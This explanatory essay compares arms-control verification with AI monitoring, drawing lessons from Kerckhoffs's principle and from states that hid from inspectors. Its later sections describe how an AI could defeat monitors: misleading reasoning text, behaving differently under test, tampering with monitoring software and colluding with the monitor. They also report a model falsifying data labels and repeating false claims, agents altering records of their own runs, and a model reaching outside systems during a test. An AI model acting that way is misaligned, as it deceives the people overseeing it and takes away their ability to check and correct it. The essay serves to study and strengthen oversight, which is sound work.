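# Monitoring a party that can study and manipulate its own monitor

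## What changes when the monitored party understands its monitor

In both arms control and AI safety, monitoring means gathering evidence about another party's conduct and judging whether it follows a rule. The monitor may be a person, an institution, an instrument or an AI system. The monitored party may be a state that has signed a treaty, a company, or an AI agent, which is a program that carries out long tasks with little human direction. A smoke detector has a simpler job because a fire cannot learn how the detector works. But a state can study the satellites overhead, and an AI agent can sometimes read the code of the software that monitors it. Either can then use that knowledge to change the evidence the monitor receives.

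### Misses and false alarms

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. In practice, a monitor collects evidence, compares it with the rule, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than some threshold. It can miss a violation, or raise a false alarm when nobody has violated anything.

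Suppose a customs sensor scans 1,000 shipments, of which 20 hold contraband. It misses two of the 20, a miss rate of 10%, and raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 honest shipments, a false alarm rate of 5%. Officers open the 67 flagged shipments and find contraband in 18, about one in four. They could raise the threshold until only 1% of honest shipments, about ten, set off the alarm, but the sensor might then miss eight of the 20 contraband shipments instead of two. With the same sensor and evidence, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

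No arms treaty eliminates both missed violations and false alarms. UNIDIR and VERTIC consider complete verifiability neither achievable nor necessary. Their test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for other states to act. False alarms also cause political harm. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Krass (1985) warned that too much emphasis on guaranteed detection would overload a system with ambiguities and suspicions. That would undermine its other purpose of letting honest parties show that they comply.

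### A speed camera at a known place

A monitor's error rates describe how it performed on one set of cases. They carry over to new cases only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and people who know about the monitor may deliberately make the new cases different.

*Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) compared speeds before and after fixed cameras were installed on two Belgian motorways with a limit of 120 km/h. Speeds were measured at five points on each road, from 3 km upstream of the camera to 3.8 km downstream. The odds that a driver exceeded the limit fell by 80% at the camera, but speeds hardly changed farther upstream and downstream. Drivers braked abruptly, passed the camera and sped up again, which traffic researchers call the kangaroo effect.

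In an invented example, a hundred drivers habitually speed along such a road. In a trial they don't know about, the camera photographs 98 of them, a miss rate of 2%. Word of its position then spreads, and 80 of the drivers learn to slow down for a few hundred metres. The camera photographs the remaining 20 and misses the 80, who still speed everywhere else. It is as accurate as ever on cars that speed past it, but the trial's 2% miss rate is now almost useless for estimating how much speeding goes undetected.

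Drivers' speed depends on whether they know where the cameras are or only that cameras exist. In *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback*, Marciano, Setter and Norman (2015) put 58 students in a driving simulator and told them all that the road had cameras and that speeding near one would cost them money. Half could see the ten cameras, while the others saw only warning signs at the start. Where the limit was 50 km/h, the median speed was 82.8 km/h with visible cameras, because students could speed between them, and 52.6 km/h with hidden ones. The students also earned small bonuses for speeding at unwatched points, so the size of the gap may not hold on a real road, but its direction fits the motorway measurements.

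Some people respond to a monitor by simply behaving better. In *The effects of speed cameras*, Corbett and Simon (1999) surveyed British drivers and sorted them into four types: conformers, who had always kept to the limit; the deterred, who slowed down because of the cameras; defiers, who ignored them; and manipulators, who slowed down only where they knew there was a camera. The deterred made up between 36% and 61% of the samples, and the manipulators between 3% and 14%. The cameras improved how the deterred drove, but mostly just made the manipulators' driving look better than it was. The true share of manipulators is uncertain because the drivers reported their own behavior and many understated their speed. An earlier survey that Corbett and Simon cite put the share at about a third.

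Traffic police may be able to tolerate a few manipulators among many deterred drivers, but arms inspectors and AI developers have less reason to. Inspectors watch a limited number of states, and a state that plans a violation has the most reason to study its inspectors. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so if one copy reacts to a monitor, the others probably will too. The choice of test cases therefore matters a great deal. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), the same AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful simulated attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

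### Kerckhoffs's principle and robustness to disclosure

Cryptographers dealt with a similar problem in the nineteenth century, because an army has to expect the enemy to capture some of its equipment. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant its material part, such as tables, dictionaries and mechanical apparatus. The key was separate, and correspondents should be able to memorise it and change it at will.

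He reasoned that even if every clerk is loyal, a secret that many people carry is at risk each time one of them goes into battle. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form of the principle: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also concludes that each secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

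By the same test, a monitor is robust to disclosure if it still works when the monitored party knows everything about it except its keys and its random draws. The keys might be the cryptographic secrets a sensor uses to sign its data, and the random draws might decide which site the inspectors visit tomorrow. A monitor works if its miss rate stays acceptable, though not necessarily zero, when the monitored party is well informed and trying to get past it.

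A visible fixed camera fails this test as a check on speeding along the whole road, though it may work well if the aim is to slow traffic at one dangerous bend. A hidden fixed camera does better, but only until drivers find it, and moving it to a new secret position is expensive. If the police instead moved their cameras every night to sites drawn at random, they could publish the number of cameras, the list of possible sites and the speed that triggers a photograph, and a driver would still not know where to slow down. However, publishing the trigger speed would lead some drivers to settle just below it.

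There is a reasonable case for keeping more secret than this. Krass held that a potential violator's uncertainty about the watcher's capabilities adds to deterrence, and it probably does. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can still withhold such details, but must not rely on their secrecy and so calculates the miss rate as though they had leaked. Krass also thought that governments had kept far too much secret, which left the public with little more than leaks and guesswork for judging whether verification worked.

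### How arms control and AI monitoring work

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three families of nuclear agreement, each with its own mix of methods.

Non-proliferation treaties require states without nuclear weapons to declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check building layouts and keep the facilities under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, relied at first on satellites, a form of "national technical means". Later treaties added declarations, on-site inspections and radar tracking of missile tests. To monitor bans on nuclear testing, a network of about 300 sensor stations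 detects the acoustic waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces.

The host of an inspection, the party on whose territory it takes place, legitimately controls part of what inspectors see. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe "managed access", under which a host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers during a visit. A cover that protects a legitimate secret looks much like one that hides a violation.

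Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each family, while an earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The strongest systems may still have missed things that nobody has discovered, since the record includes only known failures.

AI monitoring is much newer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common arrangement in which one language model, the monitor, reviews the work of another, the agent. The monitor may read the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the output it produces. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before or while it acts. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read this reasoning do better in practical settings than those that see only actions. Even so, *Chain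 of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, acknowledges that chain-of-thought monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

A program can also read the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through its network as it computes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) builds small detectors of this kind, called probes, to catch models that cheat on a task to score well.

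OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents, according to a 2026 report in the trade publication IT Brief Australia. The model reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, gives each suspicious case a category and a severity, and passes it to human staff. The agents can inspect the documentation and code behind the safeguards, and in some cases try to alter them, so the assumption that the opponent knows the system is close to literally true for this monitor.

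Monitorability is the extent to which an AI system's misconduct can be detected from the available evidence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that reasoning text will become a weaker source of evidence as models improve.

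The two settings differ most in access and speed. A developer owns the system it watches and can record everything it writes, which no arms inspector can do to a state. Inspectors usually have more time than developers. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, and one to three months if it started from irradiated fuel. The agency plans the timing of its checks around such estimates. An AI agent can finish a harmful action long before a 30-minute review begins.

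### Five points of attack

A monitored party that understands its monitor can target the evidence, the timing, the threshold, the instrument or the monitor's loyalty. The arms control examples in the first four rows of the table come from the IAEA glossary's list of methods a state might use to conceal a diversion of nuclear material.

| Point of attack | What the monitored party tries to do | Example in arms control | Counterpart in AI monitoring |
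|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Withhold true evidence (denial) or supply false evidence (deception) | Falsified records; dummy fuel assemblies as decoys, objects made to pass for something else | Reasoning text that omits or misstates the reasons for an action |
| Timing | Comply only while the monitor is looking | Borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection | Recognising a test and behaving differently during it |
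| Threshold | Keep each violation too small to raise an alarm | Removing small amounts that disappear into measurement error | Steps that each look too minor to flag |
| Instrument | Disable or alter the monitor's equipment | Tampering with surveillance cameras or seals | Altering the software that does the monitoring |
| Loyalty | Bribe, persuade or otherwise align the monitor so that it does not report (collusion) | An inspector who takes a bribe | A monitoring model that covers for the agent it reviews |

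Some of the AI entries are no longer purely hypothetical. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the most capable models available increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

One scheme can combine several of these attacks. A facility that borrows nuclear material for an inspection exploits the inspection's timing and also gives the inspectors false evidence about how much material it holds.

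Unlike the other ways to defeat a monitor, collusion can succeed even when the evidence is true, the instrument is intact and the threshold is well chosen. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may be closely related to the agent it watches. The paper therefore treats a monitor's ability to detect misconduct and its trustworthiness as separate claims, each of which needs its own test.

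Disclosure helps some attacks more than others. A party that knows the inspection dates can prepare for them, and a party that knows the threshold can try to stay under it. Knowing how a seal works is much less useful if forging one still requires a key. The IAEA publishes a good deal about its own system, including the list of concealment methods and the amounts it treats as significant (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium), but it keeps the annual plan that schedules its activities in each state internal. That is close to the division Kerckhoffs wanted, provided the state cannot work out the schedule from the pattern of earlier visits.

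## How states have hidden from and misled arms inspectors

Anyone designing a monitor needs to find out what the monitored party knows about it and which evidence that party can change. A century of arms control offers many examples of states hiding from inspectors and misleading them, which intelligence officers call denial and deception. In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, a history of American efforts to counter such practices, Bruce (2020) points out that deception can even use true information selected to mislead.

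Denial and deception usually go together, because a cover story works only if the truth stays hidden. In *Strategic Denial and Deception*, Godson and Wirtz (2000) say a deceiver needs a coherent plan, a sense of what the target will find plausible, channels that reach the target, and feedback on whether the target believes the story. Denial requires less, since a state can keep inspectors out of a building without knowing much about them.

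Violators have mostly used five methods. They hide their work, for instance by building underground or by muffling a nuclear test so that seismometers record a weaker signal. They also leave decoys for inspectors to find, schedule work for when nobody is watching, file false declarations, and obstruct inspectors who have a right to enter.

### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and the General Staff. Officers from Allied control commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

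The Allies weakened their own power to inspect Germany by requiring it to set up a liaison committee to coordinate the inspections. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the committee's first head as a Prussian general who strongly opposed the Treaty of Versailles. Liaison officers delayed or blocked visits, often citing safety, and sites almost always had warning of "surprise" inspections. During most of 1923, Germany stopped nearly all inspections in protest at the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr. Inspectors carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks of autumn 1924, but they spent much of their time at sites that expected them or chasing rumours, such as one about baby carriages that could be reassembled into machine guns.

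Advance warning made hiding easier. The Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker hid planes in German barns, then smuggled 120 of them, with 400 engines, to the Netherlands by train. He left a few airframes behind for the inspectors to find, so they would not wonder where the rest had gone. The German army reopened its General Staff under the name "Troops Office". From 1925, designers from the arms firm Krupp, working under a false name, developed tanks they called light, medium and heavy tractors.

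Germany did some of its most useful military work abroad, where the inspectors could not go. German firms developed artillery and submarines in other countries, which the Treaty of Versailles did not clearly forbid. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Officers formally left the army before they went, and aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes.

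The inspectors left in January 1927 with several disputes unresolved, and the evasions continued until Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935. Yet the Allies had known a good deal about the evasions. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its General Staff and held too much equipment. Two years later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the evasions in parliament, and little in his speech was new to the Allies except the secret work in Russia. Godson and Wirtz quote a British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, who told his German counterpart at the end, "Not one word you uttered was true", and then thanked him for lying so cleverly that the British had been able to believe it.

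Britain wanted a stable Germany, and France was growing tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles. German officials therefore benefited from knowing what the Allied governments wanted to hear, as well as where their inspectors were going. After Hitler made rearmament public, Germany switched from hiding its strength to exaggerating it. It painted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays. British estimates of German air power, which had been too low for years, soon became too high.

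### Soviet bunkers and a Siberian radar

By the 1960s the United States was photographing Soviet territory from orbit, so the Soviet Union had to hide things from cameras rather than visitors. Bruce describes two deep underground command posts outside Moscow, near Chekov and Sharapovo, from which Soviet leaders could have directed a nuclear war. In satellite pictures they looked like research facilities. The disguise lasted until the early 1980s, when a US Air Force group compared ten years of pictures and noticed changes and oddities. No treaty banned such bunkers, but a state could have disguised a forbidden site in the same way.

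The Soviet Union made much less effort to hide a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles. Such a defence would need huge radars that take five to seven years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In July 1983 American analysts found one under construction more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. Work on the site, whose largest building would rise to 19 storeys, had probably begun in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence had therefore missed it for a year or more, perhaps because analysts saw no reason to search that region closely.

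Koch and colleagues report that former Soviet officials said their government knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. The officials said a legal site farther north would have required expensive building on permafrost. When the United States complained, Soviet delegates claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty did not restrict. American analysts could check that claim from the radar's shape, because a space-tracking radar would point upward and this one pointed at the horizon.

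The dispute lasted six years, until Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Soviet planners had correctly expected satellites to find it but misjudged how the Americans would react.

### Rules against interfering with satellites and missile data

The ABM Treaty introduced the phrase "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other equipment that each country runs for itself. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification.

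*Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 SIPRI study, points out that no treaty defined "national technical means" of verification. The United States did not want to list its methods, because a list would have revealed secret ones and left any it omitted unprotected. According to American negotiators, the Soviet Union would not accept American listening posts in third countries as legitimate.

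Satellite photography caused relatively little trouble. The Soviet Union first called it illegal, then quietly dropped the objection in 1963, probably because it found its own satellites just as useful. Soviet legal writers still held that it was unlawful to use satellites to gather intelligence beyond what a treaty required, although in practice the same photograph can be used both to verify a treaty and to gather other intelligence.

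Missile tests caused a much longer argument. A missile in flight radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its engineers, and another country can listen in. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, limited how much weight a missile could carry but not how accurate it could be. Telemetry helps to show both, and any military would like to keep its missiles' accuracy secret. The negotiators allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where this "impedes verification", but they did not specify which measurements the exception covered.

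The Soviet Union had already begun encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could pick up. When the United States complained in the joint commission that handled disputes, the Soviet side reportedly asked which data the Americans needed and which of these they thought were missing. A full answer would have revealed which signals the United States could intercept, how it analysed them and how heavily it depended on them. The Americans were reluctant to give one, which made it hard for them to prove that the encryption broke the rule.

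The wording also covered other ways to withhold the data, such as recording it on a tape inside the missile or sending it in a beam so narrow that only Soviet stations could receive it. All of these methods are much easier than hiding a missile base from a camera. SIPRI doubted that the Soviet aim was to conceal an illegal missile, because everyone could detect the encryption, which made it a clumsy way to cheat in secret. It thought a complete ban on encryption was the most promising solution, but the United States never formally proposed one, possibly because parts of its armed forces wanted to keep the option. Baker describes how the two countries shared flight-test data under later treaties, which left less room for such disputes.

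### India's preparations for its 1998 tests

States can also learn how a monitor works without spies. Godson and Wirtz warn that leaks and diplomatic protests give away intelligence methods, because a government that confronts another with its evidence may reveal how it got that evidence.

India seems to have learned from an American protest how to hide preparations for a nuclear test from satellites. In 1995 American satellites photographed such preparations at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and American diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop. According to accounts published later, Indian engineers preparing for the 1998 tests did much of the work at night or between satellite passes, and returned vehicles to their usual places by morning so that each new picture looked like the last. India carried out the tests that May, and the American government learned of them when India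 announced them.

India had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the nuclear test ban, so it was hiding from a foreign intelligence service rather than treaty inspectors. It also had to keep the secret only until the explosions, and the same method works less well for a weapons factory that has to operate for years. But India needed only to know the satellites' orbits and what the analysts had noticed last time, and it didn't need access to the satellites themselves.

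### False declarations in Iraq and North Korea

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed the weapons programme it was running elsewhere. Iraq did not need to know much about the inspectors' instruments as long as inspectors did not visit the secret sites.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could inspect almost anywhere without notice. In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq listed 53 Scud-type missiles and some chemical weapons but denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. Inspections in June and September disproved the nuclear claim, but Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995.

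Iraqi officials cleared out sites before inspections and hid documents. Iraq also set up a National Monitoring Directorate, officially to help the inspectors. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, believed its real job was to follow them and prevent surprises, much as the German liaison officers had done.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they quickly handed over documents that inspectors had not been able to get, on biological weapons and on a plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They blamed Kamel for the earlier false declarations.

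Iraq's evasions also made it harder for the country to prove that it had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons. It had done so secretly in 1991, without inspectors present and often without records. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of 819 Scud missiles but could not account for all the biological weapons. Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors, apparently partly because Saddam wanted Iran and other neighbours to fear him.

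Many governments therefore concluded that Saddam Hussein still had large stocks. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found none, although American investigators later judged that he had hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq had violated its duty to account for its weapons, and this led to what the previous section calls a false alarm about whether it still had them.

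Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration much faster. In 1992 the government told the IAEA how much plutonium it had processed, and the first inspections showed that it had processed more, as Baker recounts. The government had less control over the physical traces of its earlier work than over its declaration, and it presumably underestimated what inspectors could learn from those traces. Detection did not end the programme, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

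### Knowledge of the monitor and lack of access

Some of these evasions depended much more than others on what the violator knew. The Soviet Union used encryption and India worked at night in response to particular satellites. German and Iraqi officials may have known little about the inspectors' techniques, but they often knew where the inspectors would go next.

Hiding the air base at Lipetsk and Iraq's secret nuclear sites before 1991 took much less knowledge of how inspectors worked. No inspector was going to visit them, so keeping the inspectors' methods secret would have made little difference. The Allies needed the right to follow German officers abroad, and the IAEA needed a way to find sites that Iraq had not declared.

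When an evasion failed, the evidence often came from something the violator had overlooked or could not control. Soviet engineers could disguise a bunker in the next photograph, but they could not alter the ten years of pictures already in an American archive. Iraq could not stop Kamel from talking once he had reached Jordan, however well it prepared a site for a visit. A monitor therefore has a better chance against a well-informed opponent if it has several independent sources and the opponent can't prepare for all of them at once.

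### When banned and permitted activities look alike

Some technologies make cheating easier because their permitted and banned uses look similar. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, so the great naval powers were able to limit battleships in 1922 and rely on their intelligence services to check. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to find out which it is doing.

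Whether a state admits inspectors to a site depends partly on what else they might learn there. Nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so most states have accepted inspections. But a drone factory's components and methods may also be used in many weapons and commercial products that the agreement does not cover.

Across 24 kinds of weapons technology, arms control agreements have been least likely where the technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. This group includes cyber weapons, drones and modern space weapons, which no arms control agreement limits effectively. It also includes biotechnology. States did ban biological weapons, but the ban has serious verification problems.

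A technology can become easier or harder to monitor over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s most of the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites became harder to monitor, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

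This pattern can't prove that technology decided the outcome, because some groups contain few cases and relations between the superpowers were changing at the same time. It suggests that arms control will be difficult for AI, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their software and both are spreading into many uses. Baker is more hopeful about monitoring the training of large models, which uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could check the chips if engineers first develop secure ways to do so without exposing the owner's data.

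### Habitual cheating or a good record

Koch and colleagues think that few arms agreements of the past century entirely escaped violation, and that deterring a determined violator may be nearly impossible. They cite the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", the idea that the rivalries that make states need arms control also prevent them from achieving it. Some American critics in the 1980s argued that the Soviet Union deliberately chose violations ambiguous enough for Washington to excuse.

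Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only cases in which someone had cheated. These cases are strong evidence against relying on treaties without a plan for responding to violations, but weaker evidence that inspectors cannot find violations. The Allies knew about many of Germany's violations but lacked the will to act in 1926, which better instruments would not have changed. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was finished, and the IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration early.

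SIPRI drew a more favourable conclusion about the superpowers in 1985, when nobody had yet discovered either of them secretly building up forces for a sudden military advantage. Both had such large arsenals that a useful violation would have had to be enormous. In one American scenario, the Soviet Union hid 500 missiles, each with several warheads, in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. It would also have had to hide the crews, warheads and communications. That reasoning is persuasive for large arsenals but much less so for a state without nuclear weapons, for which even one bomb would matter a great deal.

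Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failure, but few states are known to have seriously tested them. The IAEA's stronger system, which gives inspectors access to many more places, dates only from the late 1990s. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while subject to it. Iran did carry out some undeclared nuclear activities under that system, and the IAEA detected them but could not establish the details. Baker counts one allegation of serious secret cheating among the American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, 26 years after the treaty took effect.

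The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Koch and colleagues count how often states cheat, while Baker asks how often good monitors miss it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the IAEA's older system without its inspectors noticing. This supports both the critics' view of how some states behave and Baker's view that stronger inspections were worth having. Few attempts are known under the newer system, which may mean that it deters cheating or that some attempts have not come to light.

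### Evasions that nobody has discovered

Both readings leave out evasions that remain secret. Suppose states attempt 20 evasions. Monitors catch 12, and the other eight never become known. Historians would find 12 attempts and 12 detections, so the detection rate would appear to be 100% when it was actually 60%. If defectors later revealed two of the eight, the apparent rate would fall only to 12 out of 14, or about 86%.

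Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. A state that wants its bomb to deter enemies or bring prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These are good reasons, but Israel and South Africa were both slow to announce their weapons. Smaller violations, such as an undeclared stock of chemical shells or a research programme that a government quietly abandons, bring no prestige, so the reasons apply less well to them.

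The record also leaves out states that decided against cheating because they expected inspectors to catch them. Such decisions rarely leave public evidence, so the record may understate how well monitors deter cheating, even though it overstates how well they detect it. Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires knowing how many evasions took place, which is possible in a staged trial but almost never under a real treaty.

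## How an AI system can affect the evidence about its conduct

An AI agent writes much more of the evidence about its own conduct than a state under inspection does. Its monitor may read the agent's report to the user, the reasoning behind that report and the commands the agent issued, all of which the agent wrote. Inspectors can compare a state's declarations with satellite photographs that the state did not produce.

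### Who produces each kind of evidence

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked what evidence overseers use today and how it might deteriorate. Their report, *Loss of Oversight*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations.

An agent's answers and reports to its users are entirely its own work, like a state's declaration, and so are its messages to other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model that September, describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave to Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated a false claim or withheld a correction, so questioning it was not a reliable way to uncover the falsification.

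An agent chooses its actions, but other software carries them out and can keep a separate record. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert that did not depend on the model's account of events.

Records of an AI agent's actions are useful only while the agent cannot change them. The Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs, although their reasoning in those cases remained visible. Actions also reveal little about motive. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed.

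The model also produces its internal activity, but it probably has less control over this activity than over its words. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of internal activity as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by an AI reviewer and then an investigating agent. But researchers have to learn which patterns of activity go with misconduct before they can use probes to detect it, and UK AISI warns that the internal patterns of future models may be harder to interpret.

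The May report concluded that existing methods largely work on today's systems, but it identified more than 20 ways they could deteriorate. Jordan Taylor, its first author, personally thought that overseers could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, but might be "playing on easy-mode". The experts disagreed about whether future models would reason internally instead of in text and whether, if they did, watching their actions would be enough to prevent harm.

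By December, tests of unreleased models had shown more clearly that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report behind it, added that some had weakened faster than they expected. The most important changes concern reasoning text.

### Solving problems without written reasoning

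Reasoning text is good evidence partly because models have needed it to work through hard problems. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps, and anyone who finds the paper can follow the calculation. Similarly, a model that has to work out a harmful plan in writing leaves a record that a monitor can read.

Researchers therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve without first writing out any reasoning, and express the difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems without written reasoning that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for any model it had tested before was about 6 minutes, Ifeng reports.

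An independent test produced a similar but very uncertain result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports Astra's results on 37 sets of tasks that an earlier study, *Think Fast*, had collected to measure this ability. The sets included logic puzzles, science questions and programming. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to show the limit of its ability.

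On the 31 sets with short answers, the usual statistical method gave an implausible estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. Their own best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that the result depended heavily on this assumption, and the researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. Even the low end of their guess is well above the 7 minutes that *Think Fast* predicted models would exceed by 2028.

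The independent test's estimates all give the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time. By the same calculation, it succeeds four times out of five only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half. A plan with many steps that must all work would need a success rate closer to four in five. UK AISI also warned in September, when its estimate was 30 minutes, that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems during training.

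### Controlling what the reasoning shows

A model that writes out its reasoning may be able to choose what goes into it. Researchers call this ability chain-of-thought controllability. They measure it by giving a model an ordinary problem along with an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a particular word to every sentence. The score is the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction.

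OpenAI's test suite contains more than 13,000 such tasks, and the company reported results for the question-answering ones. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

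In a test more relevant to monitoring, UK AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The change was quick, since OpenAI could still describe its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor in a controllability study published in March 2026.

The ability to reason without writing and the ability to control what is written matter most in combination. A model that needs written reasoning but can't control it will tend to reveal its misconduct. A model that can control its text may also reveal its misconduct if it has to write out the steps it wants to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, and concluded that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

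Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this conclusion is too comforting. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), he compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to record train times and the price of eggs, as long as he doesn't write down what they are for. He argues that written reasoning can likewise help with a bad plan without revealing it. It is unclear how much it can help, since the parts that are safe to write down may not be the difficult ones.

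### What monitors can still learn from the reasoning

These two measures are only indirect evidence of how well a monitor will do. OpenAI also tested monitors directly, using the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one kind of test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model's answer. In other tests, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took or predict a property of its work, such as whether it cheated.

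Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap closed, especially for longer texts. The gap remained on two kinds of task, where the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. Such a justification need not be a lie, since people also give sincere explanations that leave out what swayed them.

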